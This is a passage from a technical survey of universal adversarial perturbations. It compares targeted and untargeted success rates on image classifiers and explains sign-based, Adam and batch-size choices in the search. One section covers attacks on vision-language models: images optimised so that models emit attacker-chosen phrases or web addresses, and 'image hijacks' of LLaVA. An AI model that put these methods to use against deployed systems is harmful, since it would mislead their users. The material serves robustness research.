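An attack counted as successful if the network's output on the perturbed images agreed with the target scene on more than 95% of pixels. Each search ran for 200 iterations with batches of five images and did not cap the loss, since a targeted loss doesn't need a cap. A binary search then looked for the smallest budget that worked.

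For the undefended network, the search found a pattern with a maximum change of 19.92 on the 0–255 scale. Like the ImageNet figure, this is an upper bound on robustness, and it is based on only 16 test images.

For the same network, an untargeted universal pattern needed a maximum change of 8.5, so requiring a particular scene more than doubled the change needed. When each image could have its own targeted perturbation, a maximum change of roughly 3 was enough. A chosen target is therefore much harder to reach when the same pattern must work for every image.

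### Wrong answers that miss the target

A targeted perturbation can make the classifier wrong without making it predict the target class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues, in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, measured both effects on ImageNet for eight target classes. Their search averages the gradient over batches of 32 images and passes it to Adam instead of taking its sign. Adam is an optimiser that scales each coordinate by its recent gradients. The search ran for 1,000 iterations with an ℓ∞ budget of 10.

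The table gives the mean over the eight target classes, the standard deviation across those classes, and the standard deviation across five repeated runs for a single class, sea lion.

| Network | Misclassified in any way | In the target class | Spread across classes | Spread across runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.9% | 48.6% | 13.3 | 1.2 |
| GoogLeNet | 77.7% | 59.9% | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| VGG-16 | 92.5% | 75.0% | 7.8 | 0.7 |
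| VGG-19 | 91.6% | 71.6% | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8% | 66.3% | 7.0 | 2.1 |

The pattern's success rate at causing any mistake is 14 to 41 percentage points higher than its success rate at producing the chosen target class. On AlexNet, it causes a mistake on nine images in ten but produces the target class on only about half.

The VGG results are close to those of Hirano and Takemoto, whose three target classes average 71.5% on VGG-16 and 70.8% on VGG-19 at the larger budget. The agreement could be partly luck, because the two experiments use different target classes, norms and optimisers. But the patterns have about the same total size, and the batch search processed only 32,000 images, counting repeats, while the one-at-a-time loop could process up to 200,000.

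Zhang and colleagues found that the choice of loss also mattered. Losses that compare the target's raw score with that of its strongest rival, and stop at a set margin, did better than cross-entropy, because cross-entropy changes the scores of all classes at once. With sea lion as the target, the share of images assigned to that class was 2 to 7 percentage points higher with the best of these losses than with cross-entropy, depending on the network.

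When a pattern is applied to a network it wasn't made for, the rate of reaching the target class falls much further below the overall misclassification rate. With sea lion as the target, patterns made for VGG-19 succeeded on 44.5% of images on the similar VGG-16, while patterns made for VGG-16 succeeded on 13.7% on VGG-19. Between networks of different families, the rate never exceeded 1.7%, though the same patterns caused 35% to 60% of images to be misclassified.

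### What the patterns contain

Targeted universal patterns often look like their target when their contrast is increased. Hirano and Takemoto noticed the shapes of the target objects in theirs, and Zhang and colleagues saw outlines resembling sea lions. Averaging over the batch may explain this. Each image contributes a direction that raises the target's score relative to competing classes for that image. Averaging keeps what many of these directions share and cancels what depends on a single image, so the result should look more like the target than like any of the inputs.

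To test how much of VGG-19's response comes from the pattern, Zhang and colleagues fed the network an image, a pattern and their sum, and recorded the raw scores for all 1,000 classes each time. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the scores for the sum and those for the image alone, and between the scores for the sum and those for the pattern alone. The correlation is 1 if two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

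To check the measure, they first added together 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and that photograph had the higher correlation in 96% of them.

When a universal pattern aimed at sea lion was added to an image, the scores for the combination followed those for the pattern alone and had close to zero correlation with those for the image alone. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal patterns contain dominant features and that "images behave like noise to them". An untargeted universal pattern also dominated the image, but less strongly. By contrast, perturbations made for a single image produced scores on their own that were unrelated to the final output, which suggests that they work only in combination with their image.

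A correlation doesn't prove that the original images are unimportant to the search, but Zhang and colleagues also tested this more directly by repeating the search with unrelated photographs. If the images serve mainly as background, these should work nearly as well. The photographs came from COCO and VOC, two object-detection collections, and Places365, a collection of scenes. On VGG-16, they gave mean targeted success of 75.1%, 74.7% and 73.4% respectively, compared with 75.0% for ImageNet images. But plain white images and random noise gave worse results. The search evidently needs the variety of real photographs, so the comparison of images to noise is only approximate.

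*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, by Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), examines which parts of the pattern produce the effect. The experiments used a ResNet-18 network and ImageNet-M10, a dataset of ten broad categories, such as bird, feline and truck, each made from six ImageNet classes. The search used projected gradient descent over batches, with budgets of 6.0 in the ℓ2 norm and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

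The researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a pattern and measured how often each patch alone made the model predict the target class. The most successful patches were those in which a person could most easily recognise the target, for instance by seeing a bird's head, a property the researchers call semantic locality. Some patches were much fainter than others under the ℓ2 budget, so the researchers scaled them all to the same norm to rule out differences in strength as the explanation.

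The weaker patches still contribute to the success rate. Under the ℓ∞ budget, the rate fell when Park and colleagues blanked out these patches or replaced them with copies of the strongest ones. The effect of the whole pattern is therefore not simply the sum of the effects of its recognisable parts.

They also shifted patterns horizontally and vertically, wrapping pixels that left one side of the image around to the opposite side. On 256 test images, perturbations made for single images fell to the chance level of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels. Universal patterns kept part of their effect at many larger shifts.

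They argue for this spatial invariance as follows. Suppose δ works on nearly all images, including shifted ones. Then it works on T(x), the image x shifted by T. If the network also gives about the same answer when its whole input is shifted, its answer for T(x) + δ should be about the same as for x + T⁻¹(δ), where T⁻¹ is the reverse shift. So the shifted pattern T⁻¹(δ) should work on x, and since x could be any image, T⁻¹(δ) is universal too.

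Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took small inner products between patterns as a sign of diversity. Park and colleagues disagree, because their repeated searches for one target gave patterns that looked alike but arranged the same motifs differently. A shifted copy of a pattern can have a small inner product with the original while carrying the same features.

A recognisable pattern may carry little information about the class. To measure this information, Park and colleagues built a training set in which only the perturbation indicated the label. They gave each image a random target class, added a perturbation for that class, and relabelled the image with it. A new network trained on this data and tested on clean images reached 74.5% accuracy when each perturbation was made for its own image, but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal. Chance is 10%, and even a network with random,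 fixed internal features exceeded 30%.

A perturbation starts to lose information well before it becomes fully universal. In a related test, accuracy was 34.3% when 16 images shared a perturbation and 19.1% when 256 did. The target became easy to recognise only when about 64 or more images shared one. This fits the poor transfer that Zhang and colleagues found. A universal pattern can dominate the response of the network it was made for while containing few cues that other networks use.

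### Why some classes are easier to reach

The differences between target classes are too large to be chance variation between runs. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the success rate for sea lion had a standard deviation of at most 2.5 points across repeated searches, while the spread across the eight classes was 6.6 to 13.3 points. Broccoli also had the lowest success rate of Hirano and Takemoto's three classes on every network and at both budgets.

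None of these experiments isolates the cause. Park and colleagues' results suggest that a class should be easier if a small motif is enough to identify it, because one pattern can hold several copies of the motif and their exact position matters little. That would fit the dimples of a golf ball and the repeated stones of a wall, but broccoli also has a distinctive texture, so this cannot be the full explanation.

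Similar classes may also make a target harder to reach. ImageNet has separate classes for cauliflower and cabbage, and a pattern that raises the score for broccoli may raise theirs too. Broccoli's margin over those classes would then grow by less than its score. Counting how many unsuccessful images the model assigns to each class would test this.

Park and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10 the search occasionally failed for bird and cat, and the resulting patterns lacked recognisable content. A low success rate from a single run may therefore reflect a poor search, so it is better to repeat the run before calling a class hard to reach.

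### Vision-language models

The classifier results above date from 2019 to 2021 and concern networks that choose from a fixed list of labels. Vision-language models process images and text together. Some, such as CLIP, score how well a caption matches an image, and others write answers to questions about an image. For models that write answers, the target is usually content that the attacker wants in the answer.

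Liu and Lao (2026) argue in *VisInject* that the usual attack success rates combine two events, a changed answer and the appearance of the attacker's chosen content. They measured the two separately on four small open models. For each of seven target phrases, they optimised an image to make a group of these models produce the phrase in answer to any question. A separate pretrained network then turned that image into faint noise, which they added to seven ordinary pictures. They compared the models' answers with and without the noise, in 6,615 pairs.

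A pretrained network, not a sign update, produces the final noise in this experiment. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Bai and Huang, 2026) does use signed steps, though the gradient in each step also includes the previous gradient and an estimate of future ones. The perturbation moves an image's internal representation away from those of the clean image and its caption. The attack has no target and succeeds when the model no longer ranks the correct match first.

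| | Liu and Lao | Zhang, Bai and Huang, image pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ budget | 16/255 | 12/255 |
| Step | Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Sign step of 0.15/255 |
| Iterations | 2,000 | 100 |
| Output disrupted | 66.4% of answers changed | 80.5% when matching images to captions, 89.3% for captions to images |
| Chosen target delivered | 0.756% with any related content, 0.030% word for word | No target |

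The retrieval figures are for the CLIP model used in the search. On ALBEF, a model with a different design, the same attack disrupted only 20.3% and 21.2% of matches. Zhang, Bai and Huang report higher rates for their full method, but it also replaces a word in each caption.

*LAMP*, by Ishmam, Sarker and colleagues (2026), is likewise an untargeted attack, on models that answer questions about several images at once. The attacker perturbs some of the images. The search lowers the probability of the correct answer without favouring a particular wrong one, and draws the model's attention towards the perturbed images.

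In Liu and Lao's data, changed answers outnumber answers with any target-related content by about 88 to 1. This ratio uses an automatic comparison of wording, which counts 66.4% of answers as changed but includes harmless rephrasing. A language model acting as judge found a substantial or complete change in 46.6% of answers, which still gives a ratio of about 62 to 1.

BLIP-2 greatly lowers these averages because it accounts for a third of the pairs and none of its answers changed. Without it, the automatic comparison counts about 99.5% of answers as changed, and target-related content appears in 1.1%. Liu and Lao suggest several reasons why BLIP-2's answers did not change, including its lower input resolution and the way it compresses each image into 32 internal units, but they did not test them separately.

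A universal pattern may still be able to carry a chosen message, despite the low delivery rate. The network that produced the final noise had never been trained on the target phrases, and Liu and Lao think it erased much of the phrases' detail. Some answers contained a related term instead of the exact phrase. In both word-for-word deliveries, the target was a web address and the model was Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

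Attacks that optimise the image itself have produced the chosen output much more often. Liu and Lao cite work on "image hijacks" that controlled the behaviour of LLaVA, another open vision-language model, at least 80% of the time. They also cite an attack that redirected captions to chosen web addresses with changes as small as 1/255.

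## Does taking the sign work better than using the gradient itself?

At the same nominal step size, a signed search can beat plain gradient ascent by a wide margin, probably mostly because the two methods take steps of different lengths. In experiments that tuned the step size for each method, the gap was usually under two percentage points, though those experiments attacked one input at a time.

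### What the sign discards and what it fixes

Taking the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. How much this matters depends on how one measures the size of a step. Suppose the search maximizes a loss whose gradient is g = (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The table compares the predicted increase in loss from a signed step and from a step along g.

| What the two steps have in common | Signed step | Step along g |
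|---|---|---|
| The largest change to any coordinate is α | 1.20α | 0.93α |
| The ℓ2 length is r | 0.60r | 0.92r |

The derivation of FGSM implies that, to first order, the signed step increases the loss more under a limit on each coordinate, while the gradient step increases it more under a limit on total length. For steps of equal ℓ2 length, the signed step's gain divided by the gradient step's gain is ‖g‖₁/(√n‖g‖₂), which is the cosine of the angle between g and its sign vector. This ratio is 1 if all n entries have the same size, about 0.8 if they are normally distributed around zero, and close to 1/√n if one entry is far larger than the rest combined. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes several attacks that drop or replace the sign because of this difference in direction, including the Fast Gradient Non-sign Method.

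Taking the sign makes the length of each step predictable. Liu and Tsang (2020) report in *Towards Sharper First-Order Adversary with Quantized Gradients* that most entries of the input gradient on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, lie between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, while pixel values run from 0 to 1. A plain gradient step therefore needs a large multiplier, and the right one depends on the network and the loss. It also changes during the search, because the gradient of a targeted loss shrinks as inputs reach the target class.

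### Steepest descent in the ℓ∞ norm

The derivation from FGSM put a hard limit on the step. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, use a penalty instead, which also determines how long the step should be. To lower a loss with gradient g, they choose the step η that minimises

g·η + (λ/2)‖η‖²,

where λ, the sharpness, sets how heavily the formula penalises long steps. Under the ℓ∞ norm, fix the largest entry of η at r. The best direction is then −sign(g), which makes the first term −r‖g‖₁. It remains to minimise −r‖g‖₁ + λr²/2, and the minimum is at r = ‖g‖₁/λ. The solution is

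η = −(‖g‖₁/λ)·sign(g).

With the ℓ2 norm, the same problem gives η = −g/λ, which is ordinary gradient descent. Both updates are therefore steepest descent, but under different norms.

The length of the full ℓ∞ solution is proportional to ‖g‖₁, so it shrinks as the gradient does. The sign-of-mean update omits this factor and always moves by α. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that the step size can absorb the factor, but a constant α cannot do so while the gradient changes. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) rewrites signed attacks as gradient descent with a separate step size for each coordinate. Since sign(gⱼ) = gⱼ/|gⱼ|, that step size is α/|gⱼ|, which grows as |gⱼ| shrinks. The paper identifies this step-size rule as one cause of unstable attacks.

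The choice of norm is easier to justify for a perturbation than for a network's weights, because a universal search with an ℓ∞ budget already specifies the norm. Bernstein and Newhouse argue that the ℓ∞ norm of a long list of weights has no real connection to deep learning, and that sign descent works on weights because it also follows from a norm on each layer's weight matrix.

But the argument covers only one step. If the loss were linear, plain gradient steps would also move every coordinate with a non-zero gradient to its limit, but at different speeds. Starting from zero, coordinate j would need about ε/(α|gⱼ|) steps, compared with ε/α for the signed update. With exact gradients, both updates stop at the same kind of point, where every coordinate either has a zero gradient or is at its limit with the gradient pointing outward. A real network has many such points, and the two updates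 may reach different ones.

### Adam as a smoothed sign update

Adam keeps two running averages for each coordinate, one of the gradient and one of its square. Leaving out a start-up correction and a small constant that prevents division by zero, its update is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²
δ ← δ − α·m/√v.

With β₁ = β₂ = 0, Adam's averages contain only the current gradient g, so m/√v becomes g/|g|, the sign of the gradient. Bernstein and Newhouse point out that Adam builds on RMSprop, which its inventors described in 2012 as "the mini-batch version of just using the sign of the gradient".

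With Adam's averages switched on, the step size depends on how steady the gradient is. A coordinate with a constant gradient moves by α at each step, however small that gradient is. If the gradient keeps its size but changes sign at every step, the usual β₁ = 0.9 cuts the movement to about α/19. Like the sign update, Adam ignores the gradient's overall scale, but it moves less where the gradient varies between successive batches.

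The averages make Adam more robust to noise from small batches, though Bernstein and Newhouse consider their precise role an open problem. In *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?* (2026), experiments on neural networks fit the description of Adam as smoothed sign descent better than the older view that it approximates natural gradient descent, which measures steps by how much they change the model's output distribution. The resemblance to sign descent is limited, because the convergence guarantees for Adam and sign descent rest on different smoothness conditions, according to *A Tale of Two Geometries* (2025).

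### Four optimisers with one step size

Shafahi and colleagues compared four optimisers for finding a universal perturbation against a WideResNet image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Each search used 5,000 training images, batches of 128, an ℓ∞ budget of 8 and a step size of 1. The network classified 95.2% of clean test images correctly.

| Optimiser | Movement of a pixel value in one step | Accuracy under perturbation |
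|---|---|---|
| Plain stochastic gradient (SGD) | The mean gradient | 42.56% |
| Signed PGD | Exactly 1, before clipping | 13.79% |
| Adam | About 1 if the gradient is steady, less if it changes sign | 13.30% |
| SGD with momentum | The mean gradient plus a share of the previous step | 13.08% |

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that methods with "normalized" gradients (Adam and signed PGD) converge faster and are less sensitive to the learning rate. They also found that these methods produced patterns with clearer geometric structure than the noisy pattern from plain SGD.

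The conclusion about sensitivity needs more evidence, because the published comparison uses only one learning rate. A step size of 1 also has a different effect in each optimiser. Signed PGD can take a perturbation from zero to the budget in eight steps, while plain SGD changes each pixel value by the mean gradient.

SGD with momentum had the best result, although it does not take the sign of the gradient or normalise it in any other way. Momentum of 0.9, a common setting, makes the steps up to ten times longer when the gradient is steady. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that steps need to be long enough than that taking the sign helps. The best three methods are within 0.71 percentage points of each other, and each figure has a sampling error of about a third of a point on 10,000 test images, so their order means little.

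Momentum also averages the gradient over several batches, which may explain part of its success. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested momentum in a signed search, where it cannot lengthen the steps because taking the sign fixes their size. They made patterns on AlexNet and VGG-16 together and averaged the fooling ratio over six networks. Momentum raised it from 37.2% to 54.3% with 500 training images, but only from 67.3% to 69.1% with 10,000. Averaging over batches can therefore help a great deal without longer steps, at least when there are few training images.

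### Batch gradients against the DeepFool-based search

Shafahi and colleagues also compared their signed batch search with the original DeepFool-based search. Both searches made ten passes over the same 5,000 ImageNet training images with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The signed search used a step size of 1. The accuracies below are for validation images.

| | Inception-V1 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 69.7% | 70.9% |
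| Accuracy, DeepFool-based search | 40.7% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy, signed batch search | 19.8% | 22.5% |
| Time, DeepFool-based search | 9,856 s | 6,076 s |
| Time, signed batch search | 482 s | 953 s |

The batch search was about 20 times faster than the DeepFool-based search on Inception-V1 and 6 times faster on VGG-16, and it produced much stronger patterns. Unlike the DeepFool-based search, it averages over images, raises a capped loss instead of pushing each image across a boundary, and takes the sign of the gradient. The result is good evidence for searching with batch gradients, but because these changes were made together, we can't tell from it how much the sign contributes.

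Stopping after ten passes may also have hurt the older method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues originally changed 78.9% of validation labels on GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), which is hard to reconcile with an accuracy of 40.7%. But the batch search also beat the originally published results, so its advantage doesn't depend on a weak rerun. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran the signed search as a baseline on GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, and their fooling ratios were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than the original ones.

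On the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, the signed search lowered accuracy to 13.9%, the DeepFool-based search to 20.0%, and plain SGD only to 42.56%. Plain SGD did much worse than the slow DeepFool-based method that batch gradients were meant to replace, which also suggests that SGD's steps were too short.

### Giving each method its own step size

A fair comparison tunes the step size separately for each update rule. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Rethinking PGD Attack* for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on single inputs. They tried seven step sizes between 0.2ε and 2ε for signed PGD. For raw-gradient updates, they searched step sizes from 1 to at least 30,000 because the gradients were small.

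They also tested a raw-gradient method that keeps an unclipped copy of the perturbation. The method adds each gradient step to this copy and uses a clipped version only to compute the next gradient and to produce the final result. In ordinary PGD, if a large gradient pushes a pixel's perturbation to five times the limit, clipping returns it to the limit, and a small step in the opposite direction then moves it inward. The unclipped copy keeps the value at five times the limit, so the same small step leaves the clipped value at the limit.

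The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Update | Accuracy after 1 step | Accuracy after 7 steps | Pixel values at the limit after 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 65.51% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw gradient | 58.74% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw gradient with unclipped copy | 55.65% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

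Yang and colleagues attribute the sign's strength to the large number of pixel values it moves to the limit. Under the raw-gradient update, many values stayed close to zero. The early results partly reflect different starting points, since the signed attack started at a random point and the other two at zero.

The same pattern holds across 19 combinations of model and budget on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. After seven steps, the sign beat the ordinary raw gradient in 15 combinations. The median gap across all 19 was about half a percentage point, and the largest was 4.9 points. The method with the unclipped copy beat the sign in 17 combinations and tied in 2, but its lead was never more than 1.2 points and shrank as the number of steps rose to 20.

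These results suggest that the sign's main practical benefit is to make a good step size easy to find. They may not fully apply to universal searches, which usually take hundreds of steps. Universal searches also average gradients over many inputs, so a small entry can mean that gradients with opposite signs cancelled, which cannot happen with a single input. A signed update moves that coordinate as far as one where every input's gradient has the same sign. There appears to be no comparison for universal perturbations in which each update rule's step size is tuned separately, although repeating the experiment of Shafahi and colleagues over a range of step sizes would be enough to provide one.

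### Between the sign and the full gradient

Liu and Tsang's quantised gradients keep some information about the relative sizes of the gradient's entries. Their method divides the gradient by its largest absolute entry, multiplies it by a whole number b, and rounds each entry to the nearest integer. Scaled entries smaller than 1 in absolute value become 1 or −1 instead of rounding to zero. The attack then multiplies the result by α. Setting b = 1 gives the ordinary sign update.

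For example, with b = 100, gradient entries at 100%, 30% and 0.2% of the maximum become 100, 30 and 1. Every coordinate still moves by at least α, but those with large gradients move much further. With Liu and Tsang's MNIST settings of α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, an entry of 30 can move a coordinate from zero to the limit ε in one step.

They also tested single-input attacks on networks trained to resist them, and quantisation helped most when the attack had few steps.

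| Data, budget and number of steps | Accuracy, sign | Accuracy, quantised |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3, 20 steps | 94.26% | 88.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 10 steps | 47.30% | 46.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255, 10 steps | 28.98% | 24.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, 100 steps | 45.31% | 45.32% to 45.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255, 100 steps | 14.02% | 13.87% to 14.24% |

The ranges cover values of b from 100 to 1,000, while the other quantised results use b = 1,000.

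Step length may explain much of the gain on MNIST too. If the 20-step attack used α = 0.01, signed PGD could move a pixel by at most 0.2, less than the budget. The quantised attack had no such restriction, and signed PGD needed 60 steps to match the quantised attack's 20-step result. Comparing it with a signed attack that uses a larger α would better test whether the size information itself helps.

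### Recent searches without the sign

Some recent universal searches leave out the sign because their budget or objective differs from the usual one. Lei, Jalali and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations*, attacked neural networks that recover a transmitted message from a noisy signal. They limited the perturbation's ℓ2 norm to 0.1% of the signal's. The mean gradient is the natural direction under an ℓ2 budget. They also averaged the loss over small random changes to the signal, because abrupt operations in these decoders make the gradients unstable.

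In one test, the gradient search raised the error rate of a decoder named CrossMPT from about one message in 50,000 to one in 640. Random noise with the same energy raised it only to one in 9,800. However, in all 24 test settings the gradient search did worse than a simpler method that used the main direction of variation among the gradients, scaled to the budget. The simpler method raised CrossMPT's error rate to one message in 340. The gradient search had evidently not found the best pattern, and its single reported learning rate of 0.05 may be one reason.

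Zhang, Xu and colleagues replaced the signed update with Adam in their method, arguing that Adam's adaptive steps suit an objective that keeps changing. The objective changes because, for every batch, they first adjust the network's weights and the images to make the correct answer easier for the network, and then update the perturbation against the adjusted versions. They did not test the same method with a signed update.

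Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, used both kinds of update against systems that plan a self-driving car's path from camera images. To perturb a single camera frame with noise, they took 20 signed steps of 2/255 within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. To make a universal patch for another vehicle, they used Adam and averaged the gradient over all the scenes in a drive.

Bouzidi and colleagues justify the averaging as a way to reduce the variance of the gradient, and combine it with a learning rate that starts high for exploration and falls later for fine adjustment. Each pixel in the patch could take any value from 0 to 1, so its best value could easily lie between those limits, and signed steps of constant size would keep overshooting it. In simulated drives, the patch raised the collision rate of one planner, DiffusionDrive, from 1.3% to 13.6%, compared with 2.2% for a random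 patch. They did not try signed steps on the patch, so these results don't show that Adam was the better choice.

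## How does batch size affect an update that keeps only signs?

Batch size affects both how fast a signed search moves and which pattern it reaches, because the average sign of a batch mean depends on how noisy the batch is. The batch mean itself is an unbiased estimate of the expected gradient, so the average of many batch means approaches the true gradient whether each batch holds one input or a thousand, but taking the sign of each mean removes this property.

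### How often the sign is wrong

Take a single pixel value. Let μ be its expected gradient and σ the standard deviation of the gradient from one input to another. The mean over B independent inputs has expectation μ and standard deviation σ/√B. If that mean is roughly normal, the chance that it has the wrong sign is

p = Φ(−√B·|μ|/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Each update moves the pixel value by α, in the right direction with probability 1 − p and in the wrong one with probability p. The average movement is therefore (1 − 2p)α in the right direction. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) derives the same average, written with the error function.

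Suppose |μ|/σ = 0.05, so the gradient's sign for this pixel value often differs between inputs. The table shows how the update behaves at four batch sizes.

| Batch size | Chance of a wrong sign | Average movement per step | Inputs needed to move 10α on average, without clipping | Long-run average position, with a limit of 10α | Time spent on the wrong side of zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 0.04α | 250 | 2.8α | 28% |
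| 16 | 42% | 0.16α | 1,000 | 7.4α | 3% |
| 250 | 21% | 0.57α | 4,400 | 9.6α | almost none |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0.89α | 11,300 | 9.9α | almost none |

The last two columns are for clipping at ±10α, with μ and σ held constant. The pixel value then takes a random walk between the two limits. In the long run, each position is (1 − p)/p times as likely as the position one step further in the wrong direction.

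Small batches make faster progress per input because the search takes many more steps, but the pixel value keeps moving instead of staying at its best limit. A smaller α relative to the budget would reduce this movement.

### Noise brings back some of the size information

The average movement depends on μ, even though each individual step has a fixed size. When √B·|μ|/σ is small, the average sign is close to

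√(2/π)·√B·μ/σ, or about 0.8√B·μ/σ.

When the batch is small enough that noise in each coordinate's gradient is much larger than its mean, the signed update behaves on average like a gradient step that divides each coordinate by its own noise level. Once the batch is large enough to make the signs nearly certain, every coordinate moves by the step size α, regardless of how large its gradient is.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a theory of training on this effect in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*. SignSGD is the sign-of-mean update applied to a model's weights. With noisy gradients, its progress per step grows with √B, whereas the average plain gradient step doesn't depend on B. They proved their results for a form of regression and tested the predicted effect of batch size on a language model with about 100 million parameters. A formula fitted to the model's loss curves at batch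 sizes of 64 and 128 predicted the curve at 256 well. Their theory doesn't include a clipping limit, so it describes the early part of a universal search better than the end.

Noise can help, so some researchers add it on purpose. In *Enhancing SignSGD*, Chen and Wang (2026) added random noise to the gradient's running average just before taking its sign. An image classifier trained this way on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, reached about 76% test accuracy, compared with 65% without the noise. Five times as much noise gave 73%, and a tenth as much helped only slightly. A small batch produces similar noise without this step, though the amount of noise depends on the data.

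### When inputs disagree unevenly

The formula for p relies on the noise being roughly normal. In *signSGD*, Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved that, for any noise with finite variance, the chance of a wrong sign is at most σ/(√B·|μ|). For |μ|/σ = 0.05, this bound exceeds one at both B = 16 and B = 250, so it is uninformative. If the noise is symmetric with a single peak, a sharper bound that Chen and Wang use gives at most 44% at B = 16 and 27% at B = 250, close to the 42% and 21% for normal noise.

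Skewed noise can make the average step point the wrong way. In the earlier example with three inputs, the gradients in the first coordinate were 0.9, −0.1 and −0.2, with a mean of 0.2. A batch of one input gives a negative sign two times out of three, so the average sign is −1/3. Two of the three possible pairs have a positive mean, so batches of two different inputs give an average sign of +1/3. On average, a search with batches of one follows the majority vote of the gradient signs, and larger batches bring it closer to the sign of the mean.

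Skew is likely in a targeted search because inputs that already reach the target contribute almost nothing to the gradient. A batch of 16 may contain only a few inputs that contribute much.

The convergence theorems reflect this problem. Bernstein and colleagues' main theorem requires a batch size equal to the number of steps. *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018) gives a guarantee for a batch size of one, but only for symmetric noise with a single peak. Chen and Wang make the same assumption for any constant batch size B. Their bound on the size of the gradient includes a term proportional to σ/√B, which does not shrink with more steps. Without symmetry, signed steps can fail to converge even on simple convex problems, and *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) cites examples.

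### Large entries cancelled by small ones

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with gradients from two successive batches:

- first batch: (−0.01, 0.10, 0.05, 0.70)
- second batch: (1.00, 0.02, 0.30, −0.01)

The signs are (−1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1), so the two signed steps add up to α(0, 2, 2, 0). The entries of 1.00 and 0.70 have no lasting effect, because entries of −0.01 cancel them. Liu and colleagues call this "gradient vanishing", a term that usually refers to gradients shrinking as they pass back through a deep network.

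Adding the gradients before taking the sign avoids the cancellation. Their sum is (0.99, 0.12, 0.35, 0.69), and its sign gives a single step of α(1, 1, 1, 1). If the mean of the two gradients is the true gradient, this step raises the loss by 1.075α to first order, while the two separate steps together raise it by 0.47α.

Liu and colleagues varied the batch size in SPGD, their name for the sign-of-mean update. As the batch size increased, the cosine similarity between successive gradients rose and the number of sign operations fell. The fooling ratio also rose until the batches became very large.

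Averaging alone would produce higher similarity with larger batches. If |μ|/σ were 0.05 in every coordinate, two independent batch means would have an expected cosine similarity of roughly 0.04 at B = 16, 0.38 at B = 250 and 0.71 at B = 1,000. The measurement confirms that small batches are noisy, but it doesn't show how much the noise harms the pattern.

The number of sign operations is also a poor measure of harm. In one pass over 10,000 inputs with batches of 16, no clipping, |μ|/σ = 0.05 and normal noise, the 625 signed steps add up to a movement of about 99α with a standard deviation of about 25α. The total is four standard deviations from zero, compared with five for the mean gradient over all 10,000 inputs, so taking the sign 625 times loses little information under these conditions. Most of the harm comes from skewed gradients, as in the example with two batches, and from clipping,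 which discards part of the movement accumulated in earlier steps.

### Do very large batches hurt?

Liu and colleagues argue that very large batches also produce worse patterns. Their explanation comes from research on network training, where some studies found that large batches lead to sharp optima, which are solutions whose loss changes quickly when the weights or the data change slightly. A universal pattern at a sharp optimum might work on the images used in the search but fail on new images or other networks. The noise in small batches would push the search out of such optima.

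The paper's evidence is the fall in fooling ratio at very large batch sizes, but too few steps could cause the same fall. The falling number of sign operations implies that larger batches got fewer updates. With the paper's usual 20 passes over 10,000 images, batches of 250 allow 800 updates, batches of 5,000 allow 40, and the full set allows 20. At a step size of 1/255 and a budget of 10/255, a pixel value needs 20 steps to move from one limit to the other, so a search with 20 updates has little chance to correct an early mistake.

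Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, separated these two explanations for language models by comparing batch sizes first with the same total amount of text and then with the same number of steps. When the amount of text was fixed, plain gradient descent with momentum got worse as the batch grew. With more steps it improved greatly, and after long enough training it could match Adam, so the large batches had mostly slowed its training.

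Wang and colleagues' theory also makes it less likely that moderately large batches harm a signed method. They define the critical batch size as the largest batch size that keeps the final error close to that of small batches when the total amount of data is fixed. In their regression experiments, SignSGD had a larger critical batch size than either Adam or plain gradient descent. These results concern weights, not perturbations, so they don't refute Liu and colleagues' claim.

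Varying the batch size while holding the number of updates fixed would better distinguish a sharp optimum from a search that stopped too early. Measuring fooling ratios separately on the search images and new images would also help, because a sharp optimum should widen the gap between them, while a search that stopped too early should do poorly on both. A third possible explanation is that large batches remove the noise that preserves information about gradient size, so weak and strong coordinates all move at the same speed.

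### Stochastic Gradient Aggregation

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Stochastic Gradient Aggregation (SGA), combines small and large batches. For each large batch of 250 images, it does the following:

1. Copy the current pattern δ to a trial pattern, and set a running sum G to zero.
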